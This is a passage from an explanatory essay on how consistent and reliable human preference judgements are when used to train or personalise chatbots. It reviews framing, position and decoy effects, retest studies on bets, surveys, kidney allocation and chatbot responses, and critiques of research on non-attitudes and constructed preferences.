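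If a wording distorts the answer, it makes sense for a developer to vary the wording and average the results, or to estimate the wording's effect and remove it. But if different wordings lead people to answer different questions, the average answers neither question. Suppose half the labels in the coin example come from people judging by reward collected and half from people judging by regret. The coin route would win 73% of the time in the first half and 5% in the second, or 39% overall. A model fitted to all the labels would mildly favour the direct route, which matches neither group's preference.

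"Which do you prefer?" and "Which is better behaviour?" are probably different questions too. Someone might prefer to read a flattering review of their short story while believing that a critical one is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the "better behavior" wording in their first experiment and "prefer" in the later control groups, but they also changed the route pairs and the recruitment website, so their results don't isolate the effect of the wording. A developer has reason to ask about preference if the assistant is meant to suit one person's taste, but if it is meant to meet a standard of quality, the question should name that standard.

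It can help to show people both versions and see whether they still stand by both answers. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 students made two choices on the same page:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. The popular combination adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. All 86 of the other people who were shown the combined versions chose the better one. Since nobody made the popular choice after seeing the sums, it is hard to defend the original choices as answers to a different question.

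### When two prompts mean nearly the same thing

Outside a controlled game, it is harder to tell whether a change of wording also changes the question. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset was not designed to test framing, so they searched it for prompts that happened to resemble each other.

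The researchers used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers. Only seven pairs of prompts had a similarity of at least 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, and one researcher judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words. Across those three pairs, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

| Pair judged equivalent | People who rated both | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
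| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The overall figure depends heavily on which prompts qualified. The two Goldman Sachs prompts are different questions, since one is about the degrees senior executives commonly hold and the other is about where the current chief executive studied. Almost everyone rated both as harmless, so a large gap was unlikely. Without that pair, the share of large differences would be 42 out of 181, or 23%.

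The app prompts also differ in ways a careful rater might notice. One is about finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other omits that condition and includes a request for "detailed steps". When judging a different pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat an explicit safety purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful, so by their own standard the app prompts are not clearly equivalent.

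The reactor prompts are the best evidence of a framing effect. Both are requests for a way to manipulate a reactor while defeating its safety systems, yet the average rating fell by about 15 points between the two wordings. Even here, "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" describe different acts, and "maximize reactor power output" might sound more like ordinary engineering than "rapidly increase reactivity".

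For the app prompts, the averages were almost identical even though many individual ratings changed a lot, so some must have risen and others fallen. Some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency. No annotator in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how many ratings would have moved by more than 30 points without any change in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as constructed preferences, meaning judgements that people form while answering, but carelessness or a reasonable response to small differences in meaning could also explain them.

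The same researchers surveyed 15 people. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points across two pairs, but only about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the survey adds little evidence.

### Left, right and a third option

The effect of a response's position on the screen is clearly a distortion, because moving a response from left to right doesn't change its content. Developers usually deal with this by randomising the order. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did so, and also added a copy of every label with the two routes swapped so that the fitted model could not learn to favour one position.

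Adding a swapped copy of each pair does not correct a wrong label. If a user clicked response B only because it was on the left, both copies still record B as the winner. Such errors largely cancel across thousands of labels in random order, but they may not across ten. For example, if every pair contains a shorter and a longer response, the shorter one appears on the same side at least seven times in about a third of random ten-pair sets.

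A user with no preference about length might still click the left response 70% of the time. If the shorter response is on the left in seven pairs out of ten, this user will pick it 5.8 times on average. If it is on the left in only three, they will pick it 4.2 times on average. Placing it on each side five times makes the average 5. A developer can balance one or two known features this way, but not every feature that might matter.

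Showing the same pair in both orders is more direct. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring how often a person picks the same response both times, and treat a low share as a sign of settling for the first acceptable option or anchoring on it. If the person always picks the response on the left, the two labels cancel and the model learns equal scores for both responses. Each pair requires two questions instead of one, which is a lot to ask of someone who will only answer ten.

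Adding a third response can also change the choice between the other two. Huber, Payne and Puto showed this in 1982 with consumer choices. When they added an option that was clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other, the option that was clearly better than the new one became more popular. For example, if a user is torn between a detailed answer with sources and a short answer, adding a detailed answer without sources could make the sourced answer look better than the short one, because it is clearly better than the added answer.

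The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options can't reproduce this. It gives option A the probability

P(A) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))).

Adding C makes the denominator larger, which lowers the probabilities of A and B but leaves their ratio unchanged. If A and B start at 50% each, fixed scores cannot produce 60% for A, 35% for B and 5% for C after C is added.

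A strict pairwise comparison avoids the problem because it shows only two options. But some interfaces could show several responses at once and record the chosen one as beating each of the others. In the example above, A would then beat B in 63% of the cases where users chose either one, even though users shown only A and B would split evenly. Someone reading the labels could not tell that C had caused the difference.

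### When people know they are training an AI

People may also answer differently depending on how they think their answers will be used. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to proposals from people or from an AI, and some knew beforehand that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals.

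Those participants rejected unfair offers more often, even when they would never benefit from the trained AI. According to Arts & Sciences at Washington University in St. Louis, where the researchers work, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts were between $1 and $6. So rejecting an unfair offer cost people a small amount of real money.

The notice about training arguably changes the question. Participants who see it decide not only whether to take a few dollars but also how an AI should treat people, and they can sincerely want the money while wanting the AI to be fair. A chatbot user might similarly choose an answer with careful sources because they think an assistant ought to provide them, even though they would rather read a shorter answer. That choice is useful if they want the assistant to hold them to a higher standard, but misleading if they only want answers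 they will enjoy reading.

Treiman and colleagues also invited participants back and told them that their decisions would no longer train an AI. Those who had previously trained one kept behaving as they had while training it, which the researchers interpret as a new habit. A user who has once answered with the assistant's training in mind may therefore keep doing so even after the notice is removed.

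## How often people repeat their own choice

People sometimes change their answer even when the question's format and wording stay the same. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to ask the same person the identical question again. Economists and psychologists have done this since at least 1951, at first using bets for small change.

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered bets to nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard over about four months. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) describes one participant's answers. He could accept or refuse a bet that cost him 5 cents if he lost. The prize varied between 7 and 16 cents, and he saw each version 14 times. He always refused the 7-cent prize and always accepted the 16-cent one. Between about 9 and 12 cents, he sometimes accepted and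 sometimes refused the same bet. Mosteller and Nogee estimated that he would have accepted a prize of 10.6 cents half the time.

This man became gradually more likely to accept a bet as the prize grew, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Someone with a fixed cut-off would have switched from refusing to accepting at a single prize. He was inconsistent only on bets he found about as good as not betting, so his overall rate of changed answers would have depended on how many such bets the experimenters included. Every rate in the later studies likewise depends on how many close choices the study included.

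Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to make 100 pairwise choices on two occasions and used the answers to compare theories of how people value risk. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, studied whether people become more consistent with practice. His participants made the same choices five times, and they gave the same answer from one round to the next 89.8% of the time, according to Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*.

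Spicer and colleagues adapted Hey's bets and had 155 people make each of 47 choices four times in a single laboratory session. Participants knew that the computer would play out one of their choices for real money. Two answers to the same choice matched 80.7% of the time. This is lower than in Hey's experiment, partly because he compared only neighbouring rounds, and answers matched less often when the rounds were further apart.

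The researchers suspected that the preceding questions might influence each answer, so they repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference. People repeated their choice more often when one bet had a clearly better average payoff, and also as the session went on. With practice, their choices increasingly fitted simple rules of thumb, but they did not choose the better-paying bets more often. A chatbot user who answers ten questions once gets little of this practice, so experiments with many repetitions may overstate how consistent that user would be.

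### The same question twice in one survey

Inconsistency is at least as common when people choose between political candidates or policies. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with several similar questions in between. Most of the questions described each option with a list of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

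Jenke and King point out that a figure like this measures inconsistency only if nothing relevant changed between the two answers, people don't remember being asked before, and those who drop out are as consistent as those who stay. A gap of several months makes people more likely to forget their first answer, but also gives them more time to learn something new or leave the study.

When a survey asks the same question twice, respondents have little time to change their minds or drop out, so the main risk is that they remember their first answer. In an earlier study with a similar design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Some may have noticed without mentioning it, but Jenke and King's other checks also suggested that memory was not a major problem. Dropout is a bigger problem in older studies. A 1948 survey asked Americans about their vote twice, a month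 apart. Jenke and King could establish only that between 11% and 33% changed their answer, because they did not want to assume that the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed.

### Who should get the kidney?

The large studies closest to preference labelling are about kidney transplants. Participants saw two patients side by side and had to choose one, making dozens of these comparisons per session. Boerstler and colleagues asked for 60 comparisons each weekday for two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. Most of the others used randomly generated patients, and two were attention checks in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant.

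The repeated patients swapped sides at random, and the features appeared in a different order each time. This made repeats harder to recognise. It also meant that someone who always clicked on the left would look inconsistent, whereas a fixed layout would have given them a perfect score.

The researchers designed three of the six comparisons to be easy and three to be contested. In the first easy one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 5, and A also had two elderly dependents and had waited longer. In the second contested one, B would gain 20 years and A only 10, but A had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. The results of the second study were as follows:

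| Comparison | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average modal share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the contested comparisons, individuals gave their most common answer between 50% of the time, an even split, and 100% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people repeated their own answer every time on each of the six comparisons. Stray clicks explain little of this inconsistency, because each choice in the second study opened a confirmation window, and people went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

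In the first study, three comparisons were meant to divide participants, but on two of them most favoured the same patient. Participants made their own most common choice an average of 94 to 95% of the time on those two and 90% of the time on the third.

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers. If less consistent people were more likely to drop out, the averages are too high.

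In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with far more people. They described each patient with eight features and invited participants to five sessions, with up to three days between them. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, again with the sides and the order of the features randomised. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed every attention check. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five.

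This time the researchers varied the difficulty by changing how many features favoured each patient. In the two simplest comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, each patient was better on two features and they tied on the remaining four. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Depending on the comparison, people gave their own most frequent answer 80 to 94% of the time on average. They were most consistent on the two simplest comparisons.

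The 404 people had passed every attention check and come back at least twice, so they were probably more careful than typical users. They were also members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, and transplant doctors might be either more or less consistent than they were.

### Slow answers and close calls

The evidence suggests that rushing doesn't explain why people change their answers. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only the answers in the second study that took at least nine seconds, the average modal share was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers. On the contested comparisons, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. On the most evenly split one, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to do so, compared with 9.1 seconds when they repeated their usual choice. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower participants were somewhat less consistent.

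The amount of information doesn't explain much either. The patients differed on all five features in both the first easy comparison and every contested one, yet the modal share was 99% for the easy comparison and about 87% for the contested ones.

A better explanation is that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and using the fitted weights to score both patients. On the contested comparisons, the modal share tended to be higher when the gap between the scores was larger (rank correlation 0.54).

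Part of that correlation is automatic, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated comparisons. If someone kept switching between two patients, the fitted scores for those patients would be more similar. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from comparisons that were not repeated. They still found that people were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. People who considered more features were also less consistent.

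This makes it hard to choose ten questions for a new user. Nearly everyone answers the easy kidney comparisons the same way, so the answers are very repeatable but hardly distinguish one person from another. As Boerstler and colleagues note, the difficult comparisons are the most informative about how a person decides, but they are also the ones people change their minds about.

### The same chatbot responses three days later

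Chatbot responses are harder to compare than patients described by a few numbers, and few studies have retested people's judgements of them. One that did is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like answers that draw on personal information. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot wrote one response with notes about the person and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

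| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate | 95% interval if all answers are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the 75 answers came from only ten people, and some people are more consistent than others. If each person gave about the same number of answers, and each person's outcomes were modestly correlated (0.1), the 75 answers would be worth about 45 independent ones, and the overall interval would widen to roughly 53 to 80%.

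People plausibly repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, but the difference is about 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless treated the "slightly better" labels as too inconsistent and tested their reward model only on the "much better" ones, where it reached 72.8% accuracy.

The 68% is also hard to compare with the other studies because the answer scale included "about the same". All 75 first answers named a winner, but a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. If eight were ties, for instance, people who named a winner both times would have picked the same one in 51 of 67 cases, or 76%. But a forced choice would also include pairs that seemed equally good the first time, and people would probably repeat their earlier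 answer on only about half of those.

The selection of pairs probably raised the rate at which people repeated their choice. The researchers used a language model to pick 15 pairs per person from about 100 candidates, choosing those in which the personal notes had made the most substantial difference. Drafts that differ only slightly would be harder to judge the same way twice.

Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement between raters was 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot responses and 73 to 77% for text summaries. The ten returning participants agreed with themselves about as often as different people agreed with each other in those studies. But the studies used different texts and answer scales, so this comparison doesn't establish whether people agree with themselves more than with each other. Testing that would require measuring both kinds of agreement on the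 same pairs.

### Putting the figures on one scale

The kidney studies give modal shares, while the chatbot retest gives repeat agreement, and a modal share of 80% is not the same as 80% repeat agreement. Suppose a person picks the response they favour with probability m, which is at least ½, and that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Two answers then agree with probability

a = m² + (1 − m)².

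If a person answers the same comparison many times, the share of answers that go to their most frequent choice (the modal share) approaches m. A retest with two answers per comparison gives only the average of a, which is the repeat agreement q, and not m for each comparison. We can still use q to narrow the average modal share to a range.

The lower limit holds because m − a = (2m − 1)(1 − m). Neither factor is negative when m is between ½ and 1, so m is at least a, and the average of m is at least q.

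For the upper limit, solving the first formula for m gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

As a increases, this curve rises more and more slowly. Averaging several points on such a curve gives at most the height of the curve at their average, so

q ≤ average modal share ≤ (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2.

For the chatbot retest, q is 0.68 and √(2 × 0.68 − 1) is 0.6, so the average modal share lies between 68 and 80%, ignoring ties. A user at either limit would repeat 68% of their choices. At 80%, the user favours one response in every pair and picks it four times out of five. At 68%, the user always picks the same response on 36% of pairs and picks at random on the other 64%.

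A third answer to each pair would not help tell these users apart, because both would give three identical answers on 52% of pairs. Ten answers would make the difference clear, because the first user would give ten identical answers on 11% of pairs and the second on 36%.

The conversion also works in the other direction. An average modal share of M implies repeat agreement between 1 − 2M(1 − M) and M. In this table, the repeat agreement for the kidney studies and the modal shares for the other studies come from these formulas:

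| Study | Options | Time between answers | Repeat agreement | Average modal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spicer and colleagues | Bets | Within one session | 81% | 81–89% |
| Jenke and King | Mainly candidates and policies | Within one survey | 77% | 77–87% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, contested comparisons | Kidney patients | Up to two weeks | 76–88% | 86–88% |
| Keswani and colleagues, least consistent comparison | Kidney patients | Up to two weeks | 68–80% | 80% |
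| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot responses | Three days | 68% | 68–80% |

The modal shares from the kidney studies make people look slightly more consistent than they are, because even someone who answered by tossing a coin would average above 50%. That average would be 66% over six answers, the number that a participant with three complete sessions gave in Keswani and colleagues' study, and 59% over twenty, the maximum in Boerstler and colleagues' second study.

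The chatbot retest has the lowest repeat agreement in the table, but its interval of 57 to 77% overlaps several other results. Ten people are too few to show that judgements of chatbot responses are less repeatable than other difficult choices.

### Why a group can be steadier than its members

In the second contested kidney comparison, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient, but on average each person gave their own most common answer 86.4% of the time. Most people had a usual answer, and they disagreed about which patient to choose. A developer who saw only the 52.9% total might mistake this disagreement for guessing.

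Overall results can also be stable when individual answers are not. Suppose every answer has a 60% chance of favouring response A, whoever gives it. Two answers would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. But because random variation mostly cancels out across a large sample, A's share of 1,000 answers would usually fall within 3 points of 60%, and A would almost certainly win again in a second sample.

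Broukhim and colleagues measured how quickly this happens when people rate chatbot responses. They used the intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random variation. For a single rating it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. If R is the value for one rater, the value for the average of k raters is

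kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

With four raters, this gives a reliability of 0.56 for text and 0.64 for audio, and with nine it gives 0.74 and 0.80. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that three or four raters give moderate reliability, while about nine give good reliability for audio and nearly good reliability for text.

Averaging over nine people also removes their differences in taste, so the average could reliably predict what another nine people would think but still poorly predict what any one of them thinks. A single person's rating matched the group's winner only 49 to 52% of the time in pairs that AI raters scored almost equally, and 76 to 78% of the time in pairs where the AI raters' scores differed most.

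Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, give a more extreme example. They studied whether people prefer to see an advertisement before, early in, late in or after a chatbot's answer. They compared every pair of positions in 258 conversations, with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. People answered six questions about each comparison, which produced 18,576 judgements.

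To check reliability, the researchers randomly split the conversations into two halves, fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model to each, and compared the scores for the four positions. For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, where 1 would be perfect. But this test estimates whether another set of conversations would give the same average preferences. The total number of judgements works out at one per question for each pair, so the data contain no repeated answers to show how consistent each person is.

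Individual answers were also much harder to predict than the averages. Even a model that Ai and colleagues trained on these judgements correctly predicted only 51% of new answers with the label and 56% without it, choosing between the first version, the second version and a tie.

A developer who wants to average out one user's inconsistency can use only that user's answers. If the user picks their favoured response 80% of the time, the majority of three independent answers to the same pair will match it about 90% of the time. Collecting three answers for each of ten pairs takes thirty questions.

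## What an unstable answer can mean

Asking a user the same question three times and taking the majority answer helps only if the user prefers one of the responses. Someone who picks the long answer on Monday and the short one on Thursday may generally prefer one of them and have made one uncharacteristic choice. They may also have had different things in mind on the two days, had no preference at all, misread the question the first time, or changed their mind since. These five explanations fit the same two labels but call for different actions from the developer.

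### Random choice

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value to a person fluctuates around a fixed average, and that the person picks whichever option is worth more at that moment. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, write the resulting probability as

P(A over B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

Here s is the average value, σ is the standard deviation of the fluctuations, and ρ is the correlation between the two options' fluctuations. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which, like the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If the fluctuations are uncorrelated and A's average is higher by 0.95σ, the person picks A 75% of the time.

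Under Luce's choice axiom (1959), the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. For pairs, this leads to the Bradley-Terry model, in which odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A user who chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1 should therefore choose A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

On both accounts, answers change by chance, so reversals should be most common when the user likes the two options almost equally, and equally frequent in each direction. A user who picks A 75% of the time will answer A then B in about 19% of repeats (0.75 × 0.25), and B then A equally often. If many more people switch from A to B than from B to A, chance alone is a poor explanation.

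Bakshi and colleagues tested the multiplication rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes with a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other chatbots. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times those predicted from a single score per model, which would turn a predicted 70% into 76%. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated chatbots (35%).

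Thurstone's ρ may explain this. The values of two similar answers fluctuate mostly together, so the fluctuations largely cancel when someone compares them. If ρ is 0.5 in the example above, the 75% becomes 83%. The votes show that the Bradley-Terry formula can get the amount of randomness wrong when some options are more alike than others, but because they came from many people, we can't infer from them how often one voter would repeat a choice. Users who personalise an assistant often compare two drafts from the same model, which are very similar, but Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesise that the finding extends to reward models.

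### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often build their preferences while answering. His evidence includes preference reversals, such as those between choosing and pricing bets. He asks in what sense preferences exist if two equivalent procedures rank the same options differently. Simon (2008) likewise describes people as often unsure of their preferences and liable to change them while deciding.

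A constructed preference can still be very repeatable, as with the roulette player who contradicted himself in the same way all three times. If a preference is constructed, answers should shift in a consistent direction when the format or wording draws attention to something else.

A preference that depends on what someone is thinking about can look like random choice. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Zaller, who argued that people hold several considerations about an issue and answer from whichever are salient at the time. Suppose a user prefers long answers when thinking about accuracy and short ones when thinking about time, and accuracy comes to mind three times in four. They will pick the long answer 75% of the time, just like someone with a weak fixed preference for it. We can't tell these two people apart by repeating the question, but we might by reminding both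 of them that they have a meeting in five minutes.

The idea that some people have no preference to report comes from surveys. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared Americans' answers to the same policy questions over two and four years. On some issues, people switched sides so often that they seemed to be answering almost at random. Answers four years apart typically correlated as strongly as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind should have weakened the correlation over the longer period. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he first called such answers non-attitudes in a 1970 essay.

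Converse found that a simple "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else guesses, could fit the data. If a share g of answers are guesses between two options, repeat agreement is 1 − g/2. The 68% repeat agreement in the chatbot retest could therefore come from guessing on 64% of pairs, but it could also come from mild preferences on every pair with no guessing.

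The readings differ more clearly in what should happen when the question or the delay changes:

| Reading | Same question again soon | Different format or wording | Longer delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random error around a fixed preference | Reversals mostly on close calls, equally in both directions | No consistent shift | No extra reversals |
| Constructed preference | Often the same answer, if the same considerations come to mind | Shift in a predictable direction | Few extra reversals unless the setting changes |
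| Non-attitude | Agreement about half the time | Many people take a "no opinion" option | No extra reversals |
| Misread task | A lapse can reverse even an easy answer, while a lasting misunderstanding repeats perfectly | Clearer instructions change the answer | No extra reversals |
| Real change of mind | Same answer | No consistent shift | More reversals, and the new answer lasts |

One user can fit several rows at once, with a firm view on tone, say, and none on formatting.

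### The claim that many labels are not preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the answers developers collect as feedback are not preferences, and that developers should check this before deciding how to combine or personalise them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with judgements about values, harm or unfamiliar subjects.

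They sort answers into four categories, and tried the scheme on PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants talked to chatbots and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had given the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44:

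| Category | Meaning | Suggested treatment | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference behind the answer | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever is salient | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 (9%) |
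| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it | 1 (2%) |

One person wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would produce those scores. They call another rater's scores of 87 and 54 a constructed preference, because the chatbot had declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model and a reader could see that as either balanced or evasive. Their examples of artifacts include a response that only repeated the user's message and was scored 47 and 1.

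These percentages don't measure how often raters are unreliable. All 44 cases are in the table because their scores were far apart, so the 57% describes only inconsistent cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. Kirk and colleagues looked at a different set of 44 duplicates, without requiring a large gap in scores. When one person rated identical responses to a prompt, the median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. These figures probably understate the raters' inconsistency, because the identical responses usually appeared together and people could see that they matched.

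The cases also involve scores for single responses rather than choices between two. If the reply to "Hello" scores 50 one day and 100 the next, while a rude reply would score 20 on both days, the preference label stays the same. The categories also depend on how the researchers interpreted the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, on the grounds that such content gives people nothing to have a preference about.

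The two scores may also have been given close together. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, so some identical pairs may have appeared on one screen. Scores 30 points apart for the same text on the same screen would suggest carelessness more than a change in preference.

The paper's overall rates are hard to use. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 similar ones in PRISM (20%), while an appendix reports 24,138 among 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The appendix rate stays between 54 and 55% as the threshold rises from 0.60 to 1.00. If people were giving different scores to the same content, closer matches should produce fewer large score gaps. A flat rate would make more sense if many of the pairs were different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

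### Inconsistent raters or lenient ones?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They used the harm ratings of 150 prompts from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which they also searched for wording effects.

The dataset has no repeated ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that the person rates all the prompts in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary about as much within a theme as in a random group.

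Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 20. Another gives mild prompts a 10 and serious ones a 90, whatever the theme. The first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1, so the second counts as highly inconsistent, even if that rater would give the same ratings next month. The prompts in PluriHarms differ widely in how harmful they are, because Li and colleagues designed them to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so such a rater would have many real differences to notice.

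The raters with low ratios were also stricter, with an average harm rating 13.2 points higher than that of the raters with high ratios. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. This may be because people who judge by theme rate even mild prompts as harmful when the subject is alarming.

Removing the high-ratio half therefore removes many of the lenient raters. Since the two halves are the same size, this should raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. That is enough to flip prompts near the cut-off of 50, and Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, aiming for 64% in the middle three of eleven harm levels. Removing equally lenient raters with low ratios might flip just as many. To find out whether inconsistency matters, the researchers would need to compare equally strict raters, which the published comparison doesn't do.

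The 18.6% may also be too high. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Using only low-ratio raters flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and using only high-ratio raters flipped it on 11. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may include flips from removing the consistent raters.

### Could a better noise model, more data or more attention solve it?

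Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that a richer noise model could account for the variation, for example by giving each rater their own parameters. They reply that the four categories need different treatment, and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors skewed in one direction, as the lenient harm ratings were.

The second part of this reply is weak. A model can account for a lenient rater by adding a constant to all of that rater's scores. In a pairwise comparison the constant cancels out, because only the difference between the scores matters.

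On new Chatbot Arena votes, plain scores left the odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to even. Bakshi and colleagues roughly halved that error with a richer model that had four to six extra parameters. But they needed to know in advance which chatbots were related, and when they applied the fitted correction to later releases, the improvement in head-to-head odds was too small to establish. A noise model can correct for screen position or wording if the developer records them and has enough labels to estimate their effects, but one user's ten labels are rarely enough. No noise model can determine from a 50-50 split whether someone is indifferent or torn between two things they care about.

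Guesses average out over many answers, up to a point. Suppose people with a view favour response A 80% of the time, but half of all labels are guesses. A still wins, but only 65% of the time, and the fitted score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.62. With ten labels from one user, five of them guesses, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of the guesses favour the same kind of response, such as the longer one. Effects of wording don't average out at all if everyone sees the same wording.

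Inattention is the simplest explanation for an unstable answer, but it explains the results of some studies better than others. In the second kidney study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy comparisons. If lapses of attention led them to guess, they can't have guessed on more than about 2% of those answers. Guessing at that rate on the contested comparisons would lower the share of usual answers by about 1 point, but that share was 13 points below 100%. Distraction could affect answers more when the better option isn't obvious, but people who took longer were no more consistent.

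Inattention is more plausible in PRISM. The task took 70 minutes on average, and 18 of the 44 cases were small talk that gave raters little reason to concentrate. Ghafouri and colleagues print the scores for nine cases, and in four of them one score is exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of those people may not have moved it. The researchers say inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but passing a check doesn't prove that someone was still paying attention an hour later.

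### When people don't notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes the record of their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For each participant, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected.

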